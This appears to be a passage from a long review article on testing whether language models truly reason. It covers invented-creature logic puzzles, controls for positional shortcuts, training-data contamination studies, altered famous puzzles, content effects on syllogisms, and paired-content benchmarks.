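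Sadhu and colleagues' own results suggest that a model can answer correctly without reasoning from the premises, although they argue that it can't because the invented words mean nothing to it. Another part of their test uses rules that hold unless something overrides them, as "birds fly" does until one learns that the bird is a penguin. When GPT-5.1 had just answered "yes", it was right about 97% of the time if the next fact supported that answer, but 3.5% of the time if the next fact overturned it. Repeating "yes" every time would give almost the same result. Judged only on the supporting facts, GPT-5.1 would have seemed to reason almost perfectly about invented objects.

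GPT-5.1 ran here without extended reasoning. Qwen3-32B had a similar gap of 67 points with its reasoning mode off, and one point with it on. That is strong evidence that reasoning can remove such a habit, because the model was otherwise the same. Reasoning doesn't always remove it, though. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and had practically no gap on ordinary property inheritance, but it still had a gap of 67 points on these rules.

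### Right answers with no premises at all

A model that uses a position rule still needs the premises. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, in 17 subjects from mathematics to religion. Their example is a question about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction". Physics has no Peterson interaction, so one of the four options is correct only because the model that wrote the question marked it as correct.

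All 13 models then answered the questions in new sessions, with the options shuffled. They declined to answer about a tenth of the questions and averaged 54% on the rest, where guessing would give 25%. In a second version, the writing model first made up a paragraph about its concept and then wrote a question based on it. The answering models averaged 86% without seeing the paragraph.

Ordinary test-taking strategies explain part of the models' scores. In most models' paragraph-based questions, the correct option was the longest more than half the time. Zhou and colleagues tried 340 of the questions themselves and answered 35% of the plain ones and 55% of the paragraph-based ones correctly, so people can also do better than chance. But the models scored much higher, and no single cue the researchers tested was enough to explain the models' scores.

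Recall is an unlikely explanation, because web searches for more than 90% of the concepts found nothing relevant. Older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, also scored at or slightly above chance on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that recent models learn from largely the same text and extrapolate from it in similar ways. They present this as a hypothesis, since the companies don't publish their training data.

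The same thing could easily happen with creatures. Suppose a model invents the frost-backed snorfle, describes its habits, and asks whether it eats lichen, mangoes, petrol or sand. A solver can choose lichen without reading the description. Ward's study showed that invented animals tend to resemble real ones, so a solver can guess much of the description. A solver without the premises may therefore score above chance even when the subject is invented.

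PrOntoQA mostly keeps models from guessing the answer from the question's wording, because it randomly chooses whether to ask about the true conclusion or its opposite. Questions written by people or by another model can contain clues to the answer, so the makers of those tests have to measure how often a model answers correctly from the question alone.

### Five controls

Each of these shortcuts suggests a change to the item that would expose it.

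| Control | The beaver item after the change | What a pass excludes | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the premises | Which has a flat tail, a wug or a dax? | Cues in the question or the options | Any shortcut that uses the premises, such as position |
| Reverse the order | A dax is a gorilla. A wug is a beaver. | Always choosing the first or last name | Choosing the name next to "beaver" |
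| Counterbalance the names | A dax is a beaver. A wug is a gorilla. | A preference for one name | Position |
| Make some items unanswerable | A wug is afraid of beavers. A dax is a gorilla. | Choosing the name next to "beaver"; always giving an answer | Spotting odd wording without following the premises |
| Check the steps | A wug is a beaver, beavers have flat tails, so a wug has a flat tail. | A right answer after faulty steps | Written steps that did not produce the answer |

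The first control removes the premises, after which a model's score should fall to chance. LingOly-TOO, a test built from linguistics puzzles, includes a check of this kind. If the score stays high, the test is flawed because some items can be answered without the premises, but the model may still use a different method on the complete items. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from ordinary exam questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science.

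Some of the models' correct answers without seeing the question relied on shallow cues. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen, but it answered wrongly when a gas stove replaced the engine. More often, the models' written reasoning recalled facts, ruled options out or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model reconstructed a science question, its version matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues reasonably call this a skill, but it is not the skill that a test of deduction about wugs is meant to measure.

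Reversing the order of the premises gives the clearest result when the score falls below chance. With two possible answers, a model confused by the new order would score closer to 50%, while one that answers strictly by premise position would score closer to zero. A smaller fall is harder to interpret because one order may be easier to reason from, and people are sensitive to order too. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% on one kind of two-premise inference when the more specific premise came first. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises made most of the tested models commit fewer fallacies.

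It also helps to count an item as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. Someone who guesses then scores 25%, and a solver that always picks the first name scores zero instead of 50%. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) applied this stricter scoring to the order of answer options, testing ten models that choose from a list in a single pass without writing anything first. On hard knowledge questions, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy when they had to be right in every order tested. Order therefore still affects accuracy in late 2026, at least for models that answer immediately.

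Order may still make a difference inside a model that scores perfectly in both orders. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied 16 small models on chains of number rules and found that the models that handled reordering best also tended to represent the different orders most distinctly. This is only a correlation, and tracking a rule's position may well help a model apply it.

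Counterbalancing the names is the most common of the five controls and probably the weakest. The *WUGNECTIVES* test balances its invented names carefully, but Brubaker and colleagues calculated that always choosing the first-named event would score 92.5% on items with words like "then" and "before". The same rule would score 56.4% on items with words like "after" and "once", because those sentences can more easily begin with either event. Brubaker and colleagues did not establish whether any model used the rule.

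Unanswerable items are more demanding, and a model can fail them for more than one reason. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that models which did very well on solvable questions declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Some answered even though they had noticed that information was missing. After extra training, one version of Qwen3 recognised the problem in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. A model that says wugs have flat tails because they fear beavers may therefore have misread the premise, or it may have read it correctly and chosen an answer because the question seemed to require one.

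Offering "can't tell" as an option doesn't reliably separate these cases. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models filled gaps in the information with their own assumptions, such as alphabetical order, and an explicit option to express uncertainty stopped this only in some settings. The test also needs plenty of answerable items, or a model could score well by saying "can't tell" every time.

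Checking the steps, as PrOntoQA's program does, catches answers that are right by luck, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which features of the prompt pushed models towards wrong answers, and the models wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned those features. A model's steps can also contradict its answer. In DERELAB, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the facts that undermined its earlier "yes" as weakening the conclusion, but it gave the correct new answer on only 20.3% of those turns.

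Passing all five controls would be strong evidence that a model uses the premises, but it could still have learned this form of inference from similar problems in its training data.

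## Has the model met the form of the task in training, if not the creature?

Training data could prepare a model in three ways for the question of whether Max the wumpus is hot. They could contain the exact item, word for word. They could contain the same puzzle in other words, which is soft contamination. Or they could contain nothing about Max or wumpuses, but thousands of items like this:

> Every dax is a fep. No fep is blue. Kim is a dax. Is Kim blue?

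A model that has seen an exact copy or a rewording of the item about Max can recall the answer. It can't recall that answer from the item about Kim, but a model trained on enough items like Kim's can learn a routine that also works for Max.

In most subjects it is easy to tell a reworded question from a new question of the same form. For example, asking where Julius Caesar died is clearly different from asking where Napoleon died. With invented creatures the distinction almost disappears, because the reasoning is the same whether the category is called "wumpus" or "dax". Learning to solve a puzzle about Kim therefore prepares a model for a puzzle of the same form about Max roughly as well as learning to solve a paraphrase of the Max puzzle would.

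### Three problems or ten thousand

In *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school maths problems of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next problem step by step, while the second may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern, which they liken to muscle memory. They call this exposure to similar problems task contamination, and distinguish it from the more severe case where the training data contains the test items themselves or near-copies.

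The comparison is a thought experiment, so the numbers don't mark a threshold. It also leaves out how much the 10,000 problems vary. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which the solver uses what it has found so far to choose each step and decide when to stop. A model that has seen only two-hop puzzles can apply the same two steps every time without searching. If the practice puzzles have chains of unpredictable length with misleading side branches, the model still has to search on the 10,001st puzzle. The next question is whether practice on a form raises scores on unseen items, and by how much.

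### Looking for duplicates

Outsiders can't check whether most leading models met the form of the task in training, because the companies don't publish their training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues therefore used Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They searched about 260 gigabytes of that data, made up of a 1% sample of the general text from the first phase of training and all of the post-training data, the examples that later teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

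A search for matching words would miss paraphrases, so they used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test item in two programming benchmarks, they collected the training texts with the closest embeddings and had a Gemini model judge whether any was a semantic duplicate. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

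Every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the filters that developers use to remove test items from training data, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. They also checked 190 of the judge's decisions by hand and found that it missed a fair number of real duplicates but seldom reported false ones, so the true rates are probably higher.

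They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic-grid puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Olmo 3's reported score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The Olmo team has since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the data were public.

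### Training on half a test

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further). They split each test in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. As a control, they trained it on the texts in Olmo's data that were most similar to the test items without being duplicates. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

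| Test | Extra training | Half trained on | Held-out half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Same logic, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Merely similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
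| | Merely similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Reworded, with new code | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Merely similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The murder mysteries matter most here, because MuSR generates each story from a small tree of logical facts, much as PrOntoQA generates sentences from a chain. Training on half of them raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. The held-out puzzles had the same form as the training puzzles but duplicated none of them, so the gain is direct evidence that practice on a form can greatly raise scores on unseen items.

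Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to the rest of the same test but not to related tests. The MuSR results fit that description, since the score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, hardly changed. But Olmo 3's TrueDetective scores before and after were both close to the 24% or so expected from guessing. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a test this hard might not show a real improvement.

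The control with similar texts also has a weakness. Olmo's data contained no puzzles resembling MuSR, so the "most similar" texts were not very similar. The control makes it unlikely that loosely related texts explain the gain, but it doesn't compare duplicates with new mysteries of the same form. Since the held-out half improved as much as the other half, new mysteries would probably have worked about as well as duplicates. The duplicates also came with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so part of the gain may come from imitating its method.

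The other two tests support the title less well. Paraphrases had almost no effect on ZebraLogic accuracy, and when the researchers paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled them and changed their subject matter together, accuracy fell to about 28%. With MBPP, the effect was far from shallow, because the reworded exercises raised the score on HumanEval, a related programming test, by almost 12 points.

In these experiments, the extra training used only duplicates. A second set of experiments used a more realistic proportion. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from the search results that each MBPP problem has about four semantic duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 with duplicates of murder mysteries, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on held-out mysteries than the same model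 trained without duplicates. The gain was 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Part of Olmo's gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse in the second half of training. The dose of duplicates is realistic for beginners' programming exercises, which are common on the web, but the search found no natural duplicates of the mysteries.

### A generator is also a supply of training data

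Developers can generate training questions about invented creatures without waiting for duplicates to accumulate on the web. PrOntoQA's public program generates such questions and supplies a correct proof with each one, which makes its output suitable for training.

The generator can also produce a great many items of a single form. The five-hop proof about Alex passes through five categories. With the generator's 17 category names, there are 17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 742,560 ways to name them in order, even before changing Alex's name or the property. A developer could train a model on all but one of these, and a search of the training data for the remaining item would find no exact match, even though the model had trained on 742,559 others of the same form.

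A model may also have met harder forms of the task in training. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) uses PrOntoQA-OOD, an extended version of the PrOntoQA generator that covers six rules of deduction, including proof by cases and proof by contradiction. Training data for these rules are no harder to make, since a program can generate them too.

Researchers train models on fictional items. The curriculum-learning study expanded PrOntoQA's list to 624 names so that it could teach models longer chains of reasoning. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on multi-step questions that a rule-based program had generated about entirely fictional facts. The models then did significantly better on popular tests of real-world questions. Kabra and colleagues attribute the improvement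 to the models having learned to combine pieces of knowledge, whatever the subject.

This result is evidence that not every gain from such training is shallow, because the gain carried over from invented facts to real ones. It also gives developers a legitimate reason to train on invented worlds, since the data cost almost nothing and make models better at something useful. None of this shows that the models with near-perfect scores on PrOntoQA trained on wumpuses. But developers could so easily have included items of this form that it would be rash to assume the form was new to the models.

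### How much does seeing the answer help?

The murder mysteries mix two effects, learning particular answers and learning how such puzzles work. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolates the first with 2,048 small programming tasks, each with one missing value and four options. A private registry determines the right option, and nothing in the task indicates which it is, so a model that hasn't seen the registry entry can only guess and would score about 25%.

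Singh trained two versions of each of two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each version learned the registry entries for a different half of the tasks, which were of two kinds, database queries and Python functions. Every task can therefore be compared between a version that saw its entry and one that didn't, so any difference can't be due to the exposed tasks being easier.

Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points. The effect was about the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and fell to between 2.8 and 5.6 points when he renamed the tables, columns or data fields. Changing names therefore doesn't reliably prevent recall. In LeakScale, however, a code identifying the task stayed the same in every version, and that was enough for the models to recall it. The name-replacement check on PrOntoQA left no such cue.

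These effects are modest, given that the training data repeated each registry entry 64 times. Singh also applied the extra training at reduced strength, so the effect sizes depend on his settings and aren't a general estimate of how much contamination inflates scores.

The scores without exposure are at least as relevant to creature puzzles. Those versions had trained on hundreds of tasks of exactly the same form, yet they stayed within half a point of 25%. The practice didn't help because the form of those tasks doesn't determine the answer. Practice on half of the murder mysteries raised scores on the rest by 20 points, because a mystery's form and clues together determine its answer. A wumpus puzzle also contains everything the solver needs in its premises, so practice on other wumpus puzzles can transfer fully to one that the model has never seen.

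### Puzzles that look too familiar

Familiarity can also make a model do worse. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) turned 97 famous puzzles into "unpuzzles" by changing each as little as possible so that the answer became obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

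They can't. At each meeting, two colours lose one chameleon each and the third gains two, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. To finish with one colour, the other two must both reach zero, so their difference must be a multiple of three from the start. The differences here are two, two and four, none of which is a multiple of three.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it calculated with remainders, as in the original proof, and never mentioned the pairing.

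Every model did worse on the trivial versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% on the original puzzles to 17.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Malek and colleagues also read the solutions and found that 38 of o1's 97 wrongly reused steps or assumptions from the original puzzle. Of those 38, 22 repeated nearly the whole original solution and gave a wrong answer.

Perhaps the models just find trivial questions confusing. To test this, the researchers rewrote 64 unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. The percentages for five of the nine models on this subset were as follows:

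| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of their errors. It can't have caused all of them, because even in the new setting o1 missed 41% of questions that were meant to be obvious. The five points that o3 gained amount to only about three of the 64 questions.

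Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same pattern with 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but o3 got only 59.7% of the altered versions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%. The models typically went wrong by giving the remembered solution to the original puzzle.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the failure was already shrinking. On the full set of unpuzzles, the gap fell from 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 13 for o3, so today's best models may have little of it left. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of a set of 255 puzzles written by people, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. But those puzzles aren't disguised versions of famous ones, so success on them doesn't show whether a model would still fall for the chameleons. The same benchmark sets aside 254 puzzles that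 people posted after six of its nine models had finished training. This keeps the exact puzzles out of those six models' training data, but not older puzzles that work in the same way.

An unpuzzle for wumpuses would look like an ordinary PrOntoQA item but need a different answer. For example, it could state that every wumpus is a yumpus and that Max is a yumpus, then ask whether Max is a wumpus. The premises don't settle this. A model that answers "yes" because the item looks familiar has learned to recognise the form of such items better than it has learned the rule for solving them.

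### Pelicans on bicycles

One well-known informal test gives some reason to doubt that any famous test soon ends up in the training data and loses its value, as the evidence so far might suggest. The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image written as code. Readers often wonder whether AI companies train for it. *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) answers that they would get caught, because he would try other creatures on other vehicles and see whether those came out worse.

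Castillo (2026) ran that check in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals, including a flamingo and a whale, with six vehicles, including a unicycle and a boat. Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, making 1,008 images, and another model rated them from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations.

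That could mean that pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw. So Castillo estimated how difficult each combination was for all the models together, and looked for models that did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles, or on the pair. The largest advantage on the pair was GLM-5.2's 0.35 rating points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash's advantage of 0.27 on bicycles was statistically significant at the usual threshold, but about one of 21 such estimates should be significant by chance.

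This is decent evidence against one company secretly training on that one prompt, though with only three drawings per model, a small effect could easily go unnoticed. The adjustment also compares each model with the average of the seven, so if all seven companies had trained on pelicans to the same degree, the pair would just look easier than it is. The raw ranking of 42nd makes a large shared advantage unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

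Castillo points out a more basic limit himself. If a company trains on all sorts of animals on all sorts of vehicles, every drawing improves and the pelican doesn't stand out. A rough sum shows why:

> score on a prompt = general skill + ease of the prompt + practice on that prompt + practice on the whole family

Subtracting the score on a neighbouring prompt, such as an otter on a scooter, from the score on the tested prompt cancels out general skill and practice on the whole family of prompts. After adjusting for difficulty, the difference measures only special practice on the tested prompt.

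Companies pay attention to animal-and-vehicle scenes in general. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, Willison (2026) noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that Jeff Dean, who leads Google's work on Gemini, had posted a video with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates. The video doesn't prove that Google trained on such scenes, but if it did, comparing pelicans with ostriches could fail to detect the training.

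The name-replacement check on PrOntoQA is a comparison between neighbours too, so it has the same limit.

Detecting practice on a whole family of tasks requires a test outside that family. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing each score with one from a related test that the model can already do reasonably well. If only the main score then rises, the gain is probably shallow. Shallow gains on PrOntoQA could explain why scores are much lower on ProverQA, but ProverQA's harder problems could explain the gap equally well.

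## Does the score change when only the content changes?

PrOntoQA and ProverQA differ in length, logic and subject matter, so a difference between their scores has too many possible causes. A paired design removes most of them. Researchers write each problem at least twice, with the same form but different subject matter, and compare a model's accuracy on the versions:

> gap = accuracy with familiar content − accuracy with unfamiliar content

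Two versions of a task might differ only in content, with one about Max the cat and the other about Max the wumpus. If a model does better on the cat version, its accuracy depends partly on familiar content. PrOntoQA's true, false and fictional ontologies allow this comparison.

A gap of zero is harder to interpret. As with the name-replacement check on PrOntoQA, both versions have the same form, so a model that has practised that form would do as well on questions about wumpuses as on questions about cats. A paired test can therefore detect dependence on content, but it can't show that the form was outside the training distribution.

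### When beliefs get in the way

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, looked for the same bias in language models. They wrote new problems, to reduce the chance that a model had seen them, and gave each form three kinds of content:

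| Content | Comparison | Syllogism |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | If seas are bigger than puddles, puddles are smaller than seas. | All guns are weapons, and all weapons are dangerous, so all guns are dangerous. |
| Unbelievable | If puddles are bigger than seas, seas are smaller than puddles. | All dangerous things are weapons, and all weapons are guns, so all dangerous things are guns. |
| Nonsense | If vuffs are bigger than feps, feps are smaller than vuffs. | All zoct are spuff, and all spuff are thrund, so all zoct are thrund. |

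All three syllogisms in the table are valid, but the test also had invalid ones. For example, all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the transparent gems could all be rubies.

The model was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Without worked examples, it called most syllogisms valid if the conclusion was believable or the words were nonsense, and most invalid if the conclusion was unbelievable. Whether a syllogism was actually valid made only a small difference to its answer. On the comparisons, it beat chance only with believable content, but with five worked examples about nonsense things, it scored close to the ceiling on all three kinds of content.

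The bias also depended on the question format. When Chinchilla had to pick the valid conclusion from a list of all the possible ones, it was right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and believability hardly mattered. So the model had some ability to follow the logic, but this mostly didn't show when it had to judge arguments as valid or invalid.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to human participants and to models from the PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 families. People and models did well on the comparisons with every kind of content. On the syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched prior beliefs.

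GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla had a strong tendency to call nonsense syllogisms valid, whether or not they were, so both would have scored very well on a test with only valid arguments about zoct and spuff. Tests that use invented creatures could have the same problem.

The third task was a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, since a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. In earlier studies, far more people succeeded when the rule was that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards showed beer, soda, 25 and 16.

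Lampinen and colleagues' participants did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The larger models generally did better than people, and they also tended to be more accurate on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. Lampinen and colleagues argue that critics shouldn't take a content effect as proof that a model isn't reasoning, since people show the same effect. That seems right, because the gap between realistic and arbitrary rules only measures how much accuracy depends on content, and a solver whose accuracy depends on content can still be using logic.

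The newest models in that study were early versions of Google's Gemini, and they showed similar effects. Writing out the steps reduced the effects in some large models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several later studies that still found them, including one that covered various rules of propositional logic. In 2026, a research competition tested systems on 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants, gives the scoring rule:

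> score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

If a system shows no content effect, the divisor is 1 and it keeps its full accuracy. The organisers presumably penalised this bias because they thought it still existed, but the competition doesn't establish how large it is in today's leading models.

### When knowledge supplies part of the answer

Familiar content can also help a model by supplying facts that the problem leaves out. To measure this, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, built two worlds that differ only in their names and dates. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, renamed the people, places and organisations, and moved every date by 39 years. The science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935, became Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974. The new names are consistent with each other. Vancouver is named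 after George Vancouver, so its counterpart, Metronis, is named after Altheon Metronis.

Each of the two worlds has more than 6,000 short encyclopedia articles, and the sentences are the same in both. As a check, the researchers told a model that the invented articles had real subjects, asked it to guess them, and removed every article whose subject it guessed correctly.

Both worlds have the same two tasks. The first has 1,200 questions that require combining several facts, such as who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The second has 1,000 pairs of articles, and the model must get from one to the other by following links. The table shows how closely the words of the model's answers match the correct ones, and the percentage of pairs for which it reached the second article.

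| Task | GPT-5-mini: real | Invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash: real | Invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no articles | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Questions, needed articles supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
| Questions, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Questions, searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
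| Links only | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 15.6 | 20.5 |
| Links and article text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 13.5 |

The second row is the closest to a wumpus puzzle, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. In that row, both models did slightly better in the invented world than in the real one. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts about real people and places can distract a model from the text in the prompt.

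The large gaps appear when the model has to find the information itself. With a single search, GPT-5-mini's system found 56% of the needed articles in the real world and 45% in the invented one. On the link task, models used remembered facts to navigate. One model trying to reach Brussels reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini brought in outside names like this in 48% of its steps when it could see only the links.

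So the same two models show a large gap when the premises are left out of the prompt and no gap when they are included. Both models are old by now, but newer ones had no gap left to close on questions with the articles supplied. This is little evidence about how models handle new forms, because people in the invented world still have birthplaces and cities still have namesakes, so a question about Metronis has the same form as one about Vancouver.

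Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, disguised languages instead of facts. They took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples, and replaced the letters while keeping the patterns needed to solve them. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after "e" or "i" and "-suz" after "o" or "u". The new spelling has to keep those vowels in the same pairs to preserve this pattern.

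Each problem had up to six disguised versions. The best models scored about 59% on the originals, but the highest score on the disguised versions was GPT-5's 48%. The models may have done better on the originals because they remembered the published puzzles. However, a few models showed a similar drop on five problems that the Olympiad had not yet put online, which knowledge of the languages could explain but recall of the puzzles could not.

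In a second check, the models had to answer without the examples needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, and Llama 3.3 70B got 5%. GPT-4o translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh, for instance, because it already knew Welsh. On the disguised questions, both models fell to 2% or 3%, and many of those correct answers were easy to guess, such as single digits. The disguise therefore blocks most answers from prior knowledge, but such knowledge may not explain the whole gap, since strange spelling might make a problem harder for any solver.

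Khouja and colleagues tested that possibility on people. They randomly gave 172 participants an original or a disguised version of one of six relatively easy problems, and the disguise lowered scores by 5.7 percentage points. On the same six problems, the models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, but the reasoning models' scores fell by 5.8, about as much as people's. The human result is a reason not to attribute the models' entire loss to knowledge of the languages.

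Six easy problems can't show what caused the larger gap on all 82. Among the harder problems, scores tended to drop more for languages with more speakers, which again suggests that knowledge of the language contributed to the gap.

Khouja and colleagues also counted only a model's lowest score on any version of each question, which brought GPT-5 down to 29%. Part of that fall would happen even if the versions were equally difficult, because the lowest of several noisy scores is below their average. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the newest models in the study, still had the gap, and these results can't show whether later models have closed it.

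### When the change should make no difference

Both versions in a pair can involve equally familiar things. For example, if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. In general, the answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, and the number of brothers is irrelevant.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, call this the Alice in Wonderland problem. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each one 60 times per prompt on GPT-4. A 2023 release of GPT-4 was almost always right with four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong with one brother and four sisters. Its average of 48% does not show this difference.

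Besides having different numbers, one of these versions mentions the brothers first and the other the sisters, so a shortcut based on position may have contributed to the difference in score. But neither the order nor the numbers should matter to a solver that knows the rule.

The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family. One was how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question and needs the same addition. Models that almost always failed the original did well on these, and the swings in their scores mostly disappeared. The models could therefore add one and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably count her among her brother's sisters.

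After the problem became public in May 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved all four versions almost every time. It did much worse on a variant that was not yet public, in which Alice and Bob are siblings, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that Claude had trained on the published problem. To test whether such training could produce this pattern, they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original. It went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right on most of the original versions but still did poorly on the variant. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that it did, and Claude came out only about a month after the problem.

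Reasoning models did better, but many still had large swings in their scores. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% when the problem was about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview was far steadier, but on a longer problem about circles of colleagues it scored below 60% on one version and above 80% on another that differed only in one number.

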